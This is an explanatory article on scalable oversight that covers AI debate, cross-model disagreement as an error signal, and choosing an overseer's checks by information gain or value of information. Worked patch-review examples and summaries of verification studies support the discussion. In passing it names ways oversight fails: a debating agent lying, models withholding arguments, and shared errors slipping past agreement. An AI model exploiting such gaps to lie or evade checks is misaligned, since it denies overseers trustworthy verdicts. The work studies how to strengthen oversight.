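# Choosing which tests an AI overseer should run to resolve disagreements between models

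## The problem: two models disagree and checks are limited

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems when human attention is scarce, or when the systems are better at the task than their supervisors. The field has a standard definition for each problem, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) presents both. The first, from 2016, is about making good use of limited human oversight in training. The second, from 2022, is about supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the relevant skills.

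One family of methods gives two capable models the same question and has an overseer decide which is right. The overseer may be a person or a weaker model that people trust. To help it decide, the overseer can run checks, which are any operations that return evidence on a claim, such as running a test, reading a source or asking an expert. Checks take time and money, so the overseer can run only a few per dispute. It therefore needs a checking rule, a procedure for choosing the next check and deciding when to stop.

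### Why the overseer cannot simply read both answers

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, sorted tasks by how much a human supervisor can contribute. On some tasks, a person can demonstrate the right behaviour. On others, such as making an oddly built robot do a backflip, a person cannot demonstrate the behaviour but can recognise when it is done well. On a third, harder kind, a person cannot tell whether an answer is right even with an explanation, because the behaviour is too complicated or the flaw too subtle.

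Rewarding whichever answer looks better makes this worse. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, a summary of research at OpenAI in late 2019, compare it to hiring a physicist and paying them according to how good their answers look to a layperson, which encourages lazy and incorrect answers. This can happen even when the gap in expertise is small. One question from their experiments with human debaters was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a big air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, but it is easy to write a fluent wrong explanation, and the judges found questions of this kind very confusing.

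The overseer may also lack facts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that AI's advantage over humans probably comes less from computation than from having learned things about the world that humans have not. If so, reading the two arguments carefully will sometimes not settle the dispute, and the overseer will need outside evidence. Any source of that evidence is called an oracle, though its answers can be noisy or wrong.

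Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before the output exceeds expert understanding. They note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told engineers to double their output with AI. They did so in ten months. The load on each reviewer also doubled, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat, which is mildly reassuring, although reverts only count the mistakes that somebody noticed.

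### Disagreement as a place to look

If one model classifies a patch as safe and another flags a bug in it, at least one of them is wrong. The overseer can detect this without understanding the code, so disagreements help it locate errors with little effort.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how well disagreement between models signals a wrong answer. They had one model answer a question, then ran a second model over the answer and recorded how improbable it rated each word. When a small Llama model confidently dated America's entry into the Second World War to 1942, a Qwen model gave that date a low probability. They scored the signal by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general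 knowledge, the second model's signal averaged 0.73, while the first model's own uncertainty averaged only 0.59. On some model pairings in a trivia test, however, the first model's own uncertainty did better. Still, the second model's signal takes very little compute, which makes it a practical way to choose which answers deserve a more intensive check.

A disagreement is even more useful when it comes with a specific objection. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies the checking of mathematical proofs when human experts are scarce. In its method, one component proposes possible errors and another judges whether each one is real and serious. The same model had an AUROC of 0.68 when judging whole solutions and 0.90 when judging single proposed errors. These scores aren't directly comparable, because the tasks differ and many proposed errors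 may be easy to dismiss. The end-to-end result is stronger evidence. The split method reduced the number of invalid proofs reaching human reviewers by 46% on average compared with having the model vote repeatedly, with false rejections of valid proofs held to the same low rate. When two models disagree, one can supply the proposed error in the other's answer.

The idea of setting up such disputes on purpose goes back to a 2018 paper by Irving and colleagues, then at OpenAI. In their game, called debate, two AI agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information, so one agent's win is the other's loss. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday, and one debater says Alaska while the other says Bali. The first objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second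 answers that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge only has to follow this one line of objections to a point that a layperson can assess, without comparing every destination. Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the three researchers regarded as an empirical matter. They also offered an analogy from complexity theory. With perfect play on both sides, a judge capable only of quick computations could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class thought to include problems far harder than those such a judge could verify from a single adviser's answer. Their one experiment used images of handwritten digits. A classifier that saw six random pixels named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest agent and a lying agent took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the classifier sided with the honest one 88.9% of the time, even though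 the liar could pick the most convincing wrong digit.

Debate is still at the research stage. The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a research agenda around it and lists what is still missing, including reliable human input and assurance that models do not withhold good arguments during training. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a frontier lab using such a protocol in production.

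Experiments since 2018 have had mixed results. Several studies compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues alone before the judge. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges in those studies did worse under consultancy when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed this requirement by letting every model argue for what it had actually concluded. Adding a critic then improved the judge's verdicts on code and logic puzzles in three of five pairings of models and had no effect in the other two. In the three that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to verify. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge mostly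 summarised the objection as testimony. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest that an objection helps an overseer most when the overseer checks it.

None of this helps when both models make the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work out how much slips through. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rates at which two models accept false claims, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

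p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, only 0.5% of false claims get past both models, and disagreement exposes 90% of the better model's mistakes. If their errors overlap as much as possible, 5% get past both, and disagreement exposes none of those mistakes. Real models fall somewhere in between. In tests on 15 open-weight models, up to 37% of the claims that two models' outputs agreed on were false. Two earlier papers suggest that progress alone will not fix this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially higher correlation among accurate models and among models from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes grow more similar as capability rises. It makes sense for an overseer to use checks where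 models disagree, but agreement does not guarantee that a claim is true.

### Probabilities and entropy

To compare checks, the overseer needs to describe how unsure it is and how a result would change that. It can use probability for both, as a simple example with a coin shows.

A prior is the probability that the overseer gives a hypothesis before seeing a result. Rasmussen (2016), in *Discrete Binary Distributions*, a set of Cambridge lecture notes, takes a coin that may be fair or bent and starts from a prior of 0.8 for fair and 0.2 for bent. Suppose also that a bent coin lands heads nine times in ten. Someone tosses the coin once and it comes up heads. The posterior is the probability of each hypothesis after that result, and Bayes' rule gives it. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* uses, with the notation spelled out, the rule for a hypothesis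 H and evidence E is

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / P(E).

The term P(E given H) is the likelihood, meaning how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. For the bent coin it is 0.9. The overall probability of heads is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58, so one toss landing heads raises the probability of "bent" from 0.20 to a posterior of 0.2 × 0.9 / 0.58, or about 0.31. The probability changes only because the two likelihoods, 0.9 and 0.5, differ. If the bent coin also landed heads half the time, the probability would stay at 0.20.

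Entropy puts a single number on how uncertain a probability distribution is. For two possibilities with probabilities p and 1 − p it equals

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

measured in bits. The result of tossing a fair coin has an entropy of one bit, the most that two possibilities can have. A coin with heads on both sides has none. In the example above, the question of whether the coin is fair or bent starts at 0.72 bits. After heads it stands at 0.89, which is higher than before: the toss gave the observer a reason to doubt what had looked likely. After tails it would have been 0.28. Weighting the two outcomes by how often they occur gives 0.63. A single result can leave an overseer less certain, but if its probabilities are right, a check never does so on average.

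### The patch dispute

Suppose model A says a software patch is safe, model B says it has a bug, and exactly one of them is right. The overseer initially has no reason to favour either model, so it gives each a prior probability of 0.5 of being right, and its entropy is one bit. Three checks are available.

| Check | Cost | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Full test run | 4 units | Points to the right model 90% of the time |
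| Short code reading | 1 unit | Points to the right model 70% of the time |
| Background claim about the module's history | 1 unit | True or false with equal chance, whichever model is right |

A unit might be 15 minutes of an engineer's time. Running all three checks would then take six units, or an hour and a half, which is manageable for one patch but not feasible for several hundred a week.

Ninety percent is plausible for a full test run, since test suites miss bugs. *SWE-Proof* (2026) describes an audit of AI-written patches that had passed every test in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known collection of real software problems. An adversarial auditor wrote new tests for each patch, and a test counted only if the patch failed it and the known correct fix passed. The audit overturned 26.8% of the patches. Tests can also reject a correct fix because they require a detail that only some correct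 fixes have. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) looks for these overspecified tests. On the tasks it flagged, 90% of failing patches broke nothing that had worked before and failed only the tests for the requested change, compared with 51% on unflagged tasks. Overspecified tests would produce this pattern, but so would patches that get the requested change wrong.

For simplicity, the example makes both errors equally common. A full test run favours the correct model 90% of the time, whichever model that is, and the code reading does so 70% of the time. The example also assumes that, given which model is right, an error in the test run makes an error in the code reading no more likely. Real checks seldom meet this assumption, because a quick reader may well miss the same bugs that the tests miss.

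Checking the background claim takes less than the test run, but it doesn't help resolve the disagreement. Suppose B's argument mentions that another team rewrote the module last spring. Looking this up takes one unit, and the two models could argue about it at length, but the answer is as likely to be yes if A is right as if B is right. Because the likelihoods are equal, Bayes' rule leaves the prior unchanged. A checking rule should at least avoid uninformative checks like this one.

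The overseer can choose which check to run in four main ways. It can pick the check with the highest expected information gain, which is the average reduction in its entropy about the dispute. It can pick by value of information, which is the average reduction in loss from wrong decisions, weighed against the resources the check uses. It can let the opposing model choose, as in cross-examination, where one model writes out its reasoning and the other points to the step it says is wrong. Or it can commit in advance to a partly random rule, so that neither model can be sure which claims will go unchecked. These methods can be combined. For example, an overseer might have B name the suspect line of code, choose between testing the code and reading it by value of information, and reserve some checks to be drawn at random.

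## Choosing the check expected to be most informative

*On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (Lindley, 1956) proposes a way to compare experiments before running them. It uses entropy to measure the experimenter's uncertainty, and rates each experiment by its expected information gain, which is how much the experiment would reduce that entropy on average. An overseer can rate its possible checks in the same way and run the one with the highest expected gain.

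The measure puts very different checks on one scale, so an overseer can compare a test suite with an expert's opinion or a document lookup. The gain from running two checks equals the gain from the first plus the average further gain from the second once the first result is known. Lindley had in mind research meant to learn about the world rather than to make a particular decision, so the measure doesn't require an estimate of how much harm a wrong verdict would do. This is useful for an overseer that doesn't yet know what people will do with its verdict.

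José Bernardo added another argument in *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (1979). Suppose the overseer must state a probability for each model being right, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the model that is right. Its expected score is highest when it states what it believes, and that score equals minus the entropy of its beliefs. A check that lowers this entropy by half a bit on average therefore raises the expected score by half a bit. So even someone who thinks evidence only matters for decisions can accept the measure, if the decision is what probability to report. When a dispute has only two possible answers, other scores also reward honesty, so the logarithm is a natural choice there but not the only one.

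### The formula in two forms

Write D for the question of which model is right, and R for the result of a check. The definition above is then

gain = entropy(D) − average entropy(D given R),

where the average runs over the possible results, weighted by how probable each one is. The same number comes out of

gain = entropy(R) − average entropy(R given D),

where the average runs over the possible answers to the dispute. Harikumar, Katt and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty*, credit this version to a 2011 paper by Houlsby and colleagues. Here the overseer starts from its uncertainty about what the check will return, and subtracts the uncertainty it would still have if it already knew which model was right. The two forms agree because each equals entropy(D) plus entropy(R) minus the entropy of the pair.

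A check's results are often easier to work with than the hypotheses in a dispute, because each hypothesis may take a paragraph to state while the check returns only a pass or a fail.

### The patch dispute at even odds

In the patch dispute, the overseer starts at 50/50, so its entropy is one bit. A full test run moves it to 90/10 in favour of one model or the other. That leaves 0.47 bits either way, for an expected gain of 0.53. The code reading moves it to 70/30, which leaves 0.88 bits and a gain of 0.12. The background claim leaves it at 50/50, so the gain is zero. Calculating from the results gives the same figures:

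| Check | Entropy of the result | Entropy of the result if the overseer knew which model was right | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test run | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Short code reading | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Background claim | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

An overseer following this rule runs the tests, even though they cost four times as much as reading the code, because the formula does not include cost. The gains also change as evidence comes in. Once the overseer knows the test result, reading the code adds only 0.04 bits on average, because there is less left to learn. The overseer can also miss a pair of checks that would be informative together, because it uses the rule to score only the next check.

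An overseer that always runs the check whose result it is least sure of can end up choosing the least informative one. If it starts at even odds between the models, this policy can't rank the three checks, because each result is equally likely to go either way. If it has some reason to trust model A and starts at 80/20, the policy ranks them in exactly the wrong order. The entropy of the result is then 0.83 bits for the test run, 0.96 for the code reading and 1.00 for the background claim, while the expected gains are 0.36, 0.08 and 0 bits. The overseer would therefore start with the background claim and look up who rewrote the module last spring.

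A result can be hard to predict simply because the check is noisy or irrelevant to the dispute. Subtracting entropy(R given D) removes this uncertainty and leaves only the uncertainty that comes from the dispute itself. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of trying to learn a user's taste in films by asking about ice cream. The answer would be very hard to guess but would reveal nothing about films.

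### VeriHarness: looking for evidence where attempts disagree

*VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to long office tasks such as writing reports and filling in financial workbooks. A model attempts each task ten times. The same model then acts as the overseer, with access to the source files and tools but not to reference answers or grading criteria. So the disputes are between attempts by a single model, and nobody argues for either side.

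The researchers first measured how reliable agreement among the attempts was. They compared 1,692 claims from Claude Opus 4.8's attempts at 434 tasks in APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, law and consulting work. All ten attempts agreed on 917 claims, and 34% of the agreed values were wrong. The attempts differed on the other 775. At least one attempt had the right value for 74% of these, but the most common value was right for only 47%.

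On these figures, an overseer that always picked the right value when at least one attempt gave it would raise its accuracy on disputed claims from 47% to 74%. It would still miss the errors that all ten attempts shared, which make up more than 40% of the mistakes an overseer would make by always taking the most common value. An overseer that estimated probabilities from how often each answer appeared would assign zero entropy to a value that all the attempts agreed on, and would never check it. Because such a value has a 34% chance of being wrong, its entropy is actually 0.92 bits, close to the 1 bit of a coin toss.

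VeriHarness therefore splits the work between two separate sessions of the model. A disagreement resolver finds claims on which the attempts differ, traces each value to its source and picks the check that best distinguishes between the values. It discards values that the evidence contradicts, and stops when more checking seems unlikely to change the outcome. A consensus challenger takes claims on which all the attempts agree, identifies ways they could be wrong and tests for them. In the researchers' example, two attempts give a company's revenue as 100 million and a third gives 120 million. The resolver finds from the version history that the 100 million comes from a draft that the final report replaced. All three attempts give the figure in dollars, but the challenger finds from the source file that it should be in euros. A third session reads both sets of findings, chooses the best attempt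 to build on and corrects it.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system with Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Besides APEX-Agents, they used Workspace-Bench Lite (tasks that span many files), WorkBuddy Bench (code, office and web tasks), SpreadsheetBench 2 (business spreadsheets) and JobBench (work from 35 white-collar occupations). The scores below are averages over the five benchmarks, each of which is scored on its own scale.

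| Configuration | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 49.6 | 47.2 |
| Resolver alone | 54.3 | 51.5 |
| Challenger alone | 52.6 | 50.0 |
| Both | 56.1 | 53.4 |
| Both, without the written skills | 53.8 | 51.3 |
| Same files and tools, no special procedure or skills | 53.1 | 50.7 |

With Opus, the resolver alone adds 4.7 points and the challenger alone adds 3.0. Together they add 6.5, so they mostly fix different errors. Choosing the best of the ten attempts cost $3.92 per task with Opus and $1.44 with Gemini, on top of the attempts themselves. Also correcting the chosen attempt roughly tripled the cost.

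This is good evidence for checking claims against sources, but it does not isolate the effect of Lindley's rule. Zhang and colleagues include the formula for expected information gain in their description of the resolver, but the model judges the gain qualitatively rather than computing it. They also did not test a resolver that picked its checks another way, such as at random. The results therefore don't show how much of the 4.7 points came from choosing informative checks and how much from running any sensible checks at all.

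The last two rows of the table suggest that the rule contributed little by itself. Opus scored 53.1 with the same files and tools but no special procedure, and 53.8 with the procedure but without the skills, a difference small enough to be noise. Adding the skills raised the score another 2.3 points, and the pattern was the same with Gemini. The skills are short notes, written by people, on how to examine particular kinds of document and which errors are common in them. Knowing where errors usually occur seems to have mattered more than the procedure, though such notes may be what a model needs to guess which check will be informative.

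On APEX-Agents, just by selecting among Opus's attempts, the system beat the average attempt by 6.1 points on tasks where the attempts disagreed and by 0.6 points where all ten gave the same answer. Part of this difference is automatic, because choosing between identical answers can't change the score much.

The challenger never rejected an agreed claim that was right, but it let some shared errors stand. In about 70% of those cases, it had checked a correct intermediate result and the mistake was in a later step. The researchers also had the model write new skills based on its past failures. In separate runs on two benchmarks, it wrote the same warning that a recomputation matching the other attempts does not confirm them. Repeating a wrong method returns the same wrong number, so a match is about as likely whether the answer is right or wrong, and the check provides almost no information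 gain.

### Models that calculate the gain

Choudhury and colleagues compared calculating the gain with letting a model judge it, a comparison that VeriHarness lacks. They used the game of Twenty Questions, where a player tries to identify a hidden target by asking yes-or-no questions. Their method, BED-LLM, has a language model list possible targets, discard those that contradict earlier answers and treat the rest as equally likely. The model then proposes several questions and estimates the probability of a "yes" to each question for each target. The version of the formula that starts from the entropy of the result needs only these probabilities.

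In one illustration, the hidden target is a famous man born in the twentieth century. Asking whether he is European has an expected gain of 0.80 bits, because the candidates split almost evenly and the answer is clear for each of them. Asking whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal has an expected gain of 0.01 bits. The answer has 0.89 bits of entropy, but 0.88 bits would remain even if the player knew who the man was.

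The experiment covered six models and three sets of 100 targets: animals, celebrities and things. The table gives the average success rate over the 18 combinations.

| How the model chose its next question | Targets identified |
|---|---|
| Highest expected information gain, calculated from answers | 71% |
| Most uncertain answer | 58% |
| Highest expected information gain, calculated from targets | 42% |
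| The model's own judgement of which question is most informative | 39% |
| No list of candidates; the model simply asks a question | 30% |

Calculating the gain beat judging it by 32 percentage points, even though the model chose from the same kinds of candidate questions and tracked possible targets in the same way. This casts some doubt on VeriHarness's resolver, which relies on judgement, but the doubt shouldn't be too strong. The six models are now well behind the frontier, and stronger models judged better. On animals, GPT-4o-mini succeeded 47% of the time by judgement and GPT-4o 70%. Twenty Questions is also an easy setting for the calculation because it has many possible targets and mostly clear answers, while a dispute between two models has two sides and its checks are often noisy.

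Choosing checks for their uncertain answers accounts for the 13-point gap between the top two rows. The loss was larger in a less tidy task, in which the researchers had models ask simulated users five multiple-choice questions and then recommend films. Choosing the question with the most uncertain answer worked no better than asking the model for a question. Calculating the gain produced higher-rated recommendations, most clearly when the user and the questioner were models from different families.

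The gap between 71% and 42% is more surprising, because the two forms of the formula are mathematically equal. That equality requires the probabilities to be consistent with each other, and a language model's generally aren't. Asking a model for a target and then an answer implies different probabilities from asking in the reverse order. Choudhury and colleagues found it more reliable to ask for probabilities over a few simple answers than over a huge range of possible targets. An overseer that uses a language model to estimate these numbers should therefore ask how likely each test result is if A is right and if B is right, though this doesn't guarantee that the replies can be trusted.

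Calculating expected information gain at every turn is slow. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, moved the calculation into training. They rewarded two Qwen models, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, for asking questions with high expected gain and for finding the target quickly. The trained models chose questions without calculating the gain and ran 25 to 36 times faster than BED-LLM. On new categories of targets, training more than doubled the smaller model's success rate and raised the larger model's by 4.2 points on animals and 1.8 on plants. Because the reward combined both goals, the experiment doesn't show how much rewarding information gain contributed.

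Two of their other results call for caution. In their own implementation, BED-LLM with the larger model did worse on animals than the untrained model, so the large improvements in the original BED-LLM paper may depend on implementation details. The training also carried over poorly to a medical diagnosis test in which the model questions a simulated patient. Accuracy rose only from 46.7% to 47.6% for the smaller model and from 54.1% to 54.2% for the larger one.

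### Inputs on which two programs differ

When the dispute is over which of two programs is right, a computer can search for informative checks, which are inputs on which the programs return different outputs. An input that gives the same output from both can't show which one is right. When the outputs differ, at least one program is wrong, and the overseer only has to decide which output the specification calls for.

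Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *S*, built this into a method for choosing among programs written by a model. The method runs the programs on some initial inputs and groups those that behave alike. For each pair of groups, it takes one program from each and asks a language model for inputs on which the two should behave differently. It runs both programs on those inputs and shows the outputs to the model, which picks the better program. On recent competitive programming problems, this selected a correct program 57.5% of the time on average across four models, compared with 55.7% when a model compared the programs by reading them and 55.3% when it wrote complete tests with inputs and expected outputs (the paper prints 53.1% for the last figure, which does not match its own rows). The improvements are modest and come from single runs, but all four models did best with the differing inputs,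 probably because the model never has to predict what a program will output, which it often gets wrong.

Once a check finds an input on which two programs differ, the overseer must still judge which output is correct. If exactly one program is right, with even odds on which, and the overseer judges correctly 95% of the time, the check provides 0.71 bits of information, more than the full test run in the patch example. If the overseer can only guess, the check provides none. *BACE* (2026) describes a way to postpone this judgement. When two programs have behaved identically on every test so far, a language model writes a script that generates new inputs aimed at cases where they might differ. If the outputs diverge, the system keeps both as rival tests, at least one of which must be wrong, and uses Bayesian updating on the other programs and tests to filter out the bad one.

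Such methods depend on where the inputs come from. *Semantic Voting* (2026) kept a set of candidate programs fixed and changed only the inputs used to compare them. Inputs written by a language model led to a correct choice 94% to 98% of the time, against about 89% for random inputs and 86% for the few examples in the problem statement. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) got good results without model-written inputs by using coverage-guided fuzzing, which keeps changing the inputs to reach parts of a program that earlier ones did not exercise. This is more directed than random testing, and with models accessed over the internet, the whole process took about 5% of the time of earlier methods. But the system then chooses by a form of voting, picking a program from the largest group that behaves alike. On the disputed office claims in VeriHarness,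 the most common answer was wrong more often than right.

Nunez and Najafirad (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, calculate how informative a test is. They train one model to write both programs and tests. The model writes 16 programs for each programming task, and the system scores each one by the share of known correct tests it passes. The reward for a new test equals the information that its passes and failures carry about those scores, so a test that every program passes gets no reward.

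The researchers compared the information reward with a simpler reward for any test that all the correct programs pass, even one too easy for any program to fail. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the information reward solved an average of 35.9% of problems on its first try across five coding benchmarks, compared with 33.9% with the simpler reward and 33.5% with no test-writing. Repeating the training from scratch changed the average by 0.6 points, so the advantage is probably real, though small.

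Nunez and Najafirad had to add a condition to the formula so that it gives no reward to tests that worse programs tend to pass more often than better ones. A test that good programs reliably fail and bad programs reliably pass carries a lot of information, because an overseer that knows this can reverse the result. In the patch dispute, a test run that pointed to the wrong model 90% of the time would still be worth 0.53 bits, but an overseer that took it at face value would be wrong nine times out of ten. Nunez and Najafirad can apply the condition only because every training task comes with correct tests. Their method could teach a model to propose informative checks, but in a live dispute the overseer has no such tests and must estimate the reliability of each check itself.

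## Choosing the check that is worth most to the decision

Expected information gain measures how much an overseer can expect to learn from a check, regardless of how the answer is used. Raiffa and Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Ronald Howard, in *Information Value Theory* (1966), instead judged evidence by how much it improves the decision that follows. For an overseer, a check's value of information is the average amount by which it would reduce the harm from wrong verdicts. The overseer should run the check only if that reduction outweighs the resources the check uses.

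Authors define "value of information" differently. According to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, Raiffa and Schlaifer meant the increase in expected utility, while Howard meant the most a decision maker should pay for the information. Both definitions rank checks in the same order for someone who cares only about average losses, as the examples below assume. *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark about finding questions that bear on a larger one, uses the term for the expected fall in entropy, which is really information gain.

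### How to calculate it

The overseer first finds the verdict with the lowest expected loss on its present probabilities. It then does the same for each result that the check could return, using the probabilities it would have after that result. The value is the difference:

value = lowest expected loss now − average of the lowest expected loss after the result.

A check's expected value to the decision is never negative because, as Tuisov (2026) points out in *Search as Computation Allocation*, the overseer can always ignore the result and keep its original verdict.

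The calculation only works if the check can change the verdict. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, on average, a check does not lower the risk of accepting a patch, because the overseer's probabilities after the check average to its probability before it. An overseer that valued checks by this reduction in risk, minus their price, would count every check as a loss and never run one.

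The value of perfect information is how much the overseer's decision would improve, on average, if it could learn the truth before deciding. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* describes this as an upper bound on the gain from any new information. The bound is easy to compute because it doesn't depend on how reliable the actual checks are. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* uses the bound to stop a clinical trial when even perfect information would be worth less than the cost of continuing.

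### The patch dispute with a 90% prior

Suppose the overseer starts out 90% confident that the patch is safe, perhaps because model A has usually been right about such patches. Let the loss from accepting a buggy patch or rejecting a safe one be 20, in the same units as the checks. Accepting the patch unchecked has an expected loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2.

Perfect information would reduce the expected loss by those 2 units, so a test run that adds 4 can't be worthwhile. The code reading adds only 1, so it could still be worthwhile. If the reading points to a bug, the probability of a bug rises from 10% to 21%. Accepting is still the better verdict, so the reading has no value. Even a test run that added no loss would be worth nothing here, because a failed run raises the probability of a bug to exactly 50%, where the two verdicts have the same expected loss.

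Yet the test run has an expected information gain of 0.21 bits and the code reading 0.04. Information that changes someone's beliefs only a little is worthless when they clearly prefer one option, a general point that *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) traces to Radner and Stiglitz (1984). At even odds, with the same losses, the test run would be worth 8 units and the reading 4.

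Now suppose a bug in production is worse, so accepting a buggy patch means a loss of 100, while rejecting a safe one still means a loss of 20. The expected loss is 10 if the overseer accepts without checking and 18 if it rejects without checking. It would still accept if it had to decide now, but it should reject once the probability of a bug passes one in six.

After a test run, the overseer accepts a buggy patch 1% of the time, which adds 1 to the expected loss, and rejects a safe one 9% of the time, which adds 1.8. The test run therefore lowers the expected loss from 10 to 2.8, a reduction of 7.2, while running it counts as a loss of 4. After a code reading, the overseer accepts a buggy patch 3% of the time and rejects a safe one 27% of the time. The expected loss is then 8.4, a reduction of 1.6, while the reading counts as a loss of 1. Either check is worth running on its own, but the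 test run reduces the loss more.

The next table varies the loss from accepting a buggy patch and holds the other inputs fixed. The information gains are 0.21 and 0.04 bits in every row.

| Cost of accepting a buggy patch | Best verdict without a check | Value of perfect information | Value of the test run | Value of the code reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Accept | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | Accept | 10 | 7.2 | 1.6 |
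| 180 | Either | 18 | 14.4 | 7.2 |
| 1,000 | Reject | 18 | 6.2 | 0 |
| 2,000 | Reject | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Higher stakes make checking more valuable only up to a point. A patch that passes the tests still has a 1.2% chance of containing a bug. If a bug would cause a loss of 2,000, that risk is too high, so the overseer would reject the patch whatever the test results.

Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this for an AI agent that must decide whether to re-check a remembered fact before acting on it. In their example, the agent can reasonably use a stored shipping address unchecked to send printed documents, but should confirm it before sending something valuable. If a mistake would be serious enough and the check is imperfect, the agent does best to skip the check and decline to act. They built a system on this principle and tested it in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment, where it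 spent 33.9% less on checks than a static policy with the same inputs. Both policies let every safe action through and blocked every harmful one that they could assess. In a second environment, AppWorld, a simplified version spent 21.3% less but completed slightly fewer tasks, 28% against 30.5%.

### When value and information gain disagree

Before subtracting the price of each check, the test run is worth at least as much as the code reading in every row of the table. This would hold for any losses, because the overseer could imitate the reading by running the tests and flipping a quarter of the results at random. When checks make different kinds of mistake, which one is worth more can depend on the losses.

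The overseer could also run a static analyser, a program that scans code for known faults. If the analyser catches one bug in four and never raises a false alarm, it provides 0.09 bits of information under the 90% prior, less than half as much as the test run. But when it flags a bug, the overseer knows to reject the patch. If either error means a loss of 20 units, the analyser avoids that loss 2.5% of the time, so it is worth 0.5 and the test run is worth nothing. If accepting a buggy patch means a loss of 100 instead, the test run is worth more, at 7.2 against the analyser's 2.5.

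Tuisov proves that choosing checks by information gain can be arbitrarily bad, using a problem with two unknowns of very different importance. Suppose a report has a 50% chance of using the wrong date format and a 5% chance of exposing customer data. A mistaken verdict means a loss of 1 for the date format and 100 for the data exposure. Checking the date format gains one bit of information and reduces the expected loss by 0.5. Checking for data exposure gains only 0.29 bits but reduces the expected loss by 5. An overseer that chooses by information gain would therefore check the date format.

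A check with very low information gain does have low value. Tuisov shows that a check is worth at most the largest possible loss times the square root of half its information gain, measured in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). This bound is loose. When the largest loss is 100 units, it gives 12 for the code reading, which is actually worth 1.6. The bound is mainly useful for discarding checks that have almost nothing to do with the dispute. Value and information gain match exactly under the logarithmic score that Bernardo studied. For other decisions, information gain can be a poor guide when some mistakes are much worse than others.

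Tuisov notes that when an overseer can measure the resources a check uses in the same units as losses, it should generally subtract them from the check's value rather than divide the value by them. If the test run used 5 units instead of 4, the code reading would have the better ratio of value to resources, 1.6 against 1.44, but the test run would still save more overall, 2.2 units against 0.6.

### Checks that are worthless alone

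In this example, the prior is again 90%, and either error causes a loss of 100 units. Neither check alone can raise the probability of a bug above 50%, so each is worth nothing by itself. But if both point to a bug, the probability reaches 70%, and the overseer should reject the patch. Together, the two results are worth 3.6 units.

The overseer can read the code first and run the tests only if the reading points to a bug, which happens 34% of the time. This takes 1 + 0.34 × 4 = 2.36 units on average, so the plan is worth following. An overseer that scored one check at a time would give each a value of zero and run neither. One that followed information gain would start with the test run, which alone takes 4 units, more than the pair is worth.

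The order of checks can matter even when single checks have value. With losses of 100 and 20, running only the tests has a total expected loss of 6.8 units, counting both the check and the remaining errors. Reading first and testing only if the reading points to a bug lowers the total to 6.6. Reading after a test run would add nothing because it could no longer change the verdict, but reading first often lets the overseer skip the tests, which take more resources. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) notes that several pieces of information can be worth more or less together than the sum of their separate values.

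Wang and colleagues' system looks two checks ahead whenever no single check seems worth its cost. In one ToolSandbox configuration, looking only one check ahead caused the system to decline most safe actions, and only 17% went ahead. Looking two checks ahead raised that share to 100%, with no harmful actions in either case. The average cost of checks rose from 0.06 to 1.21.

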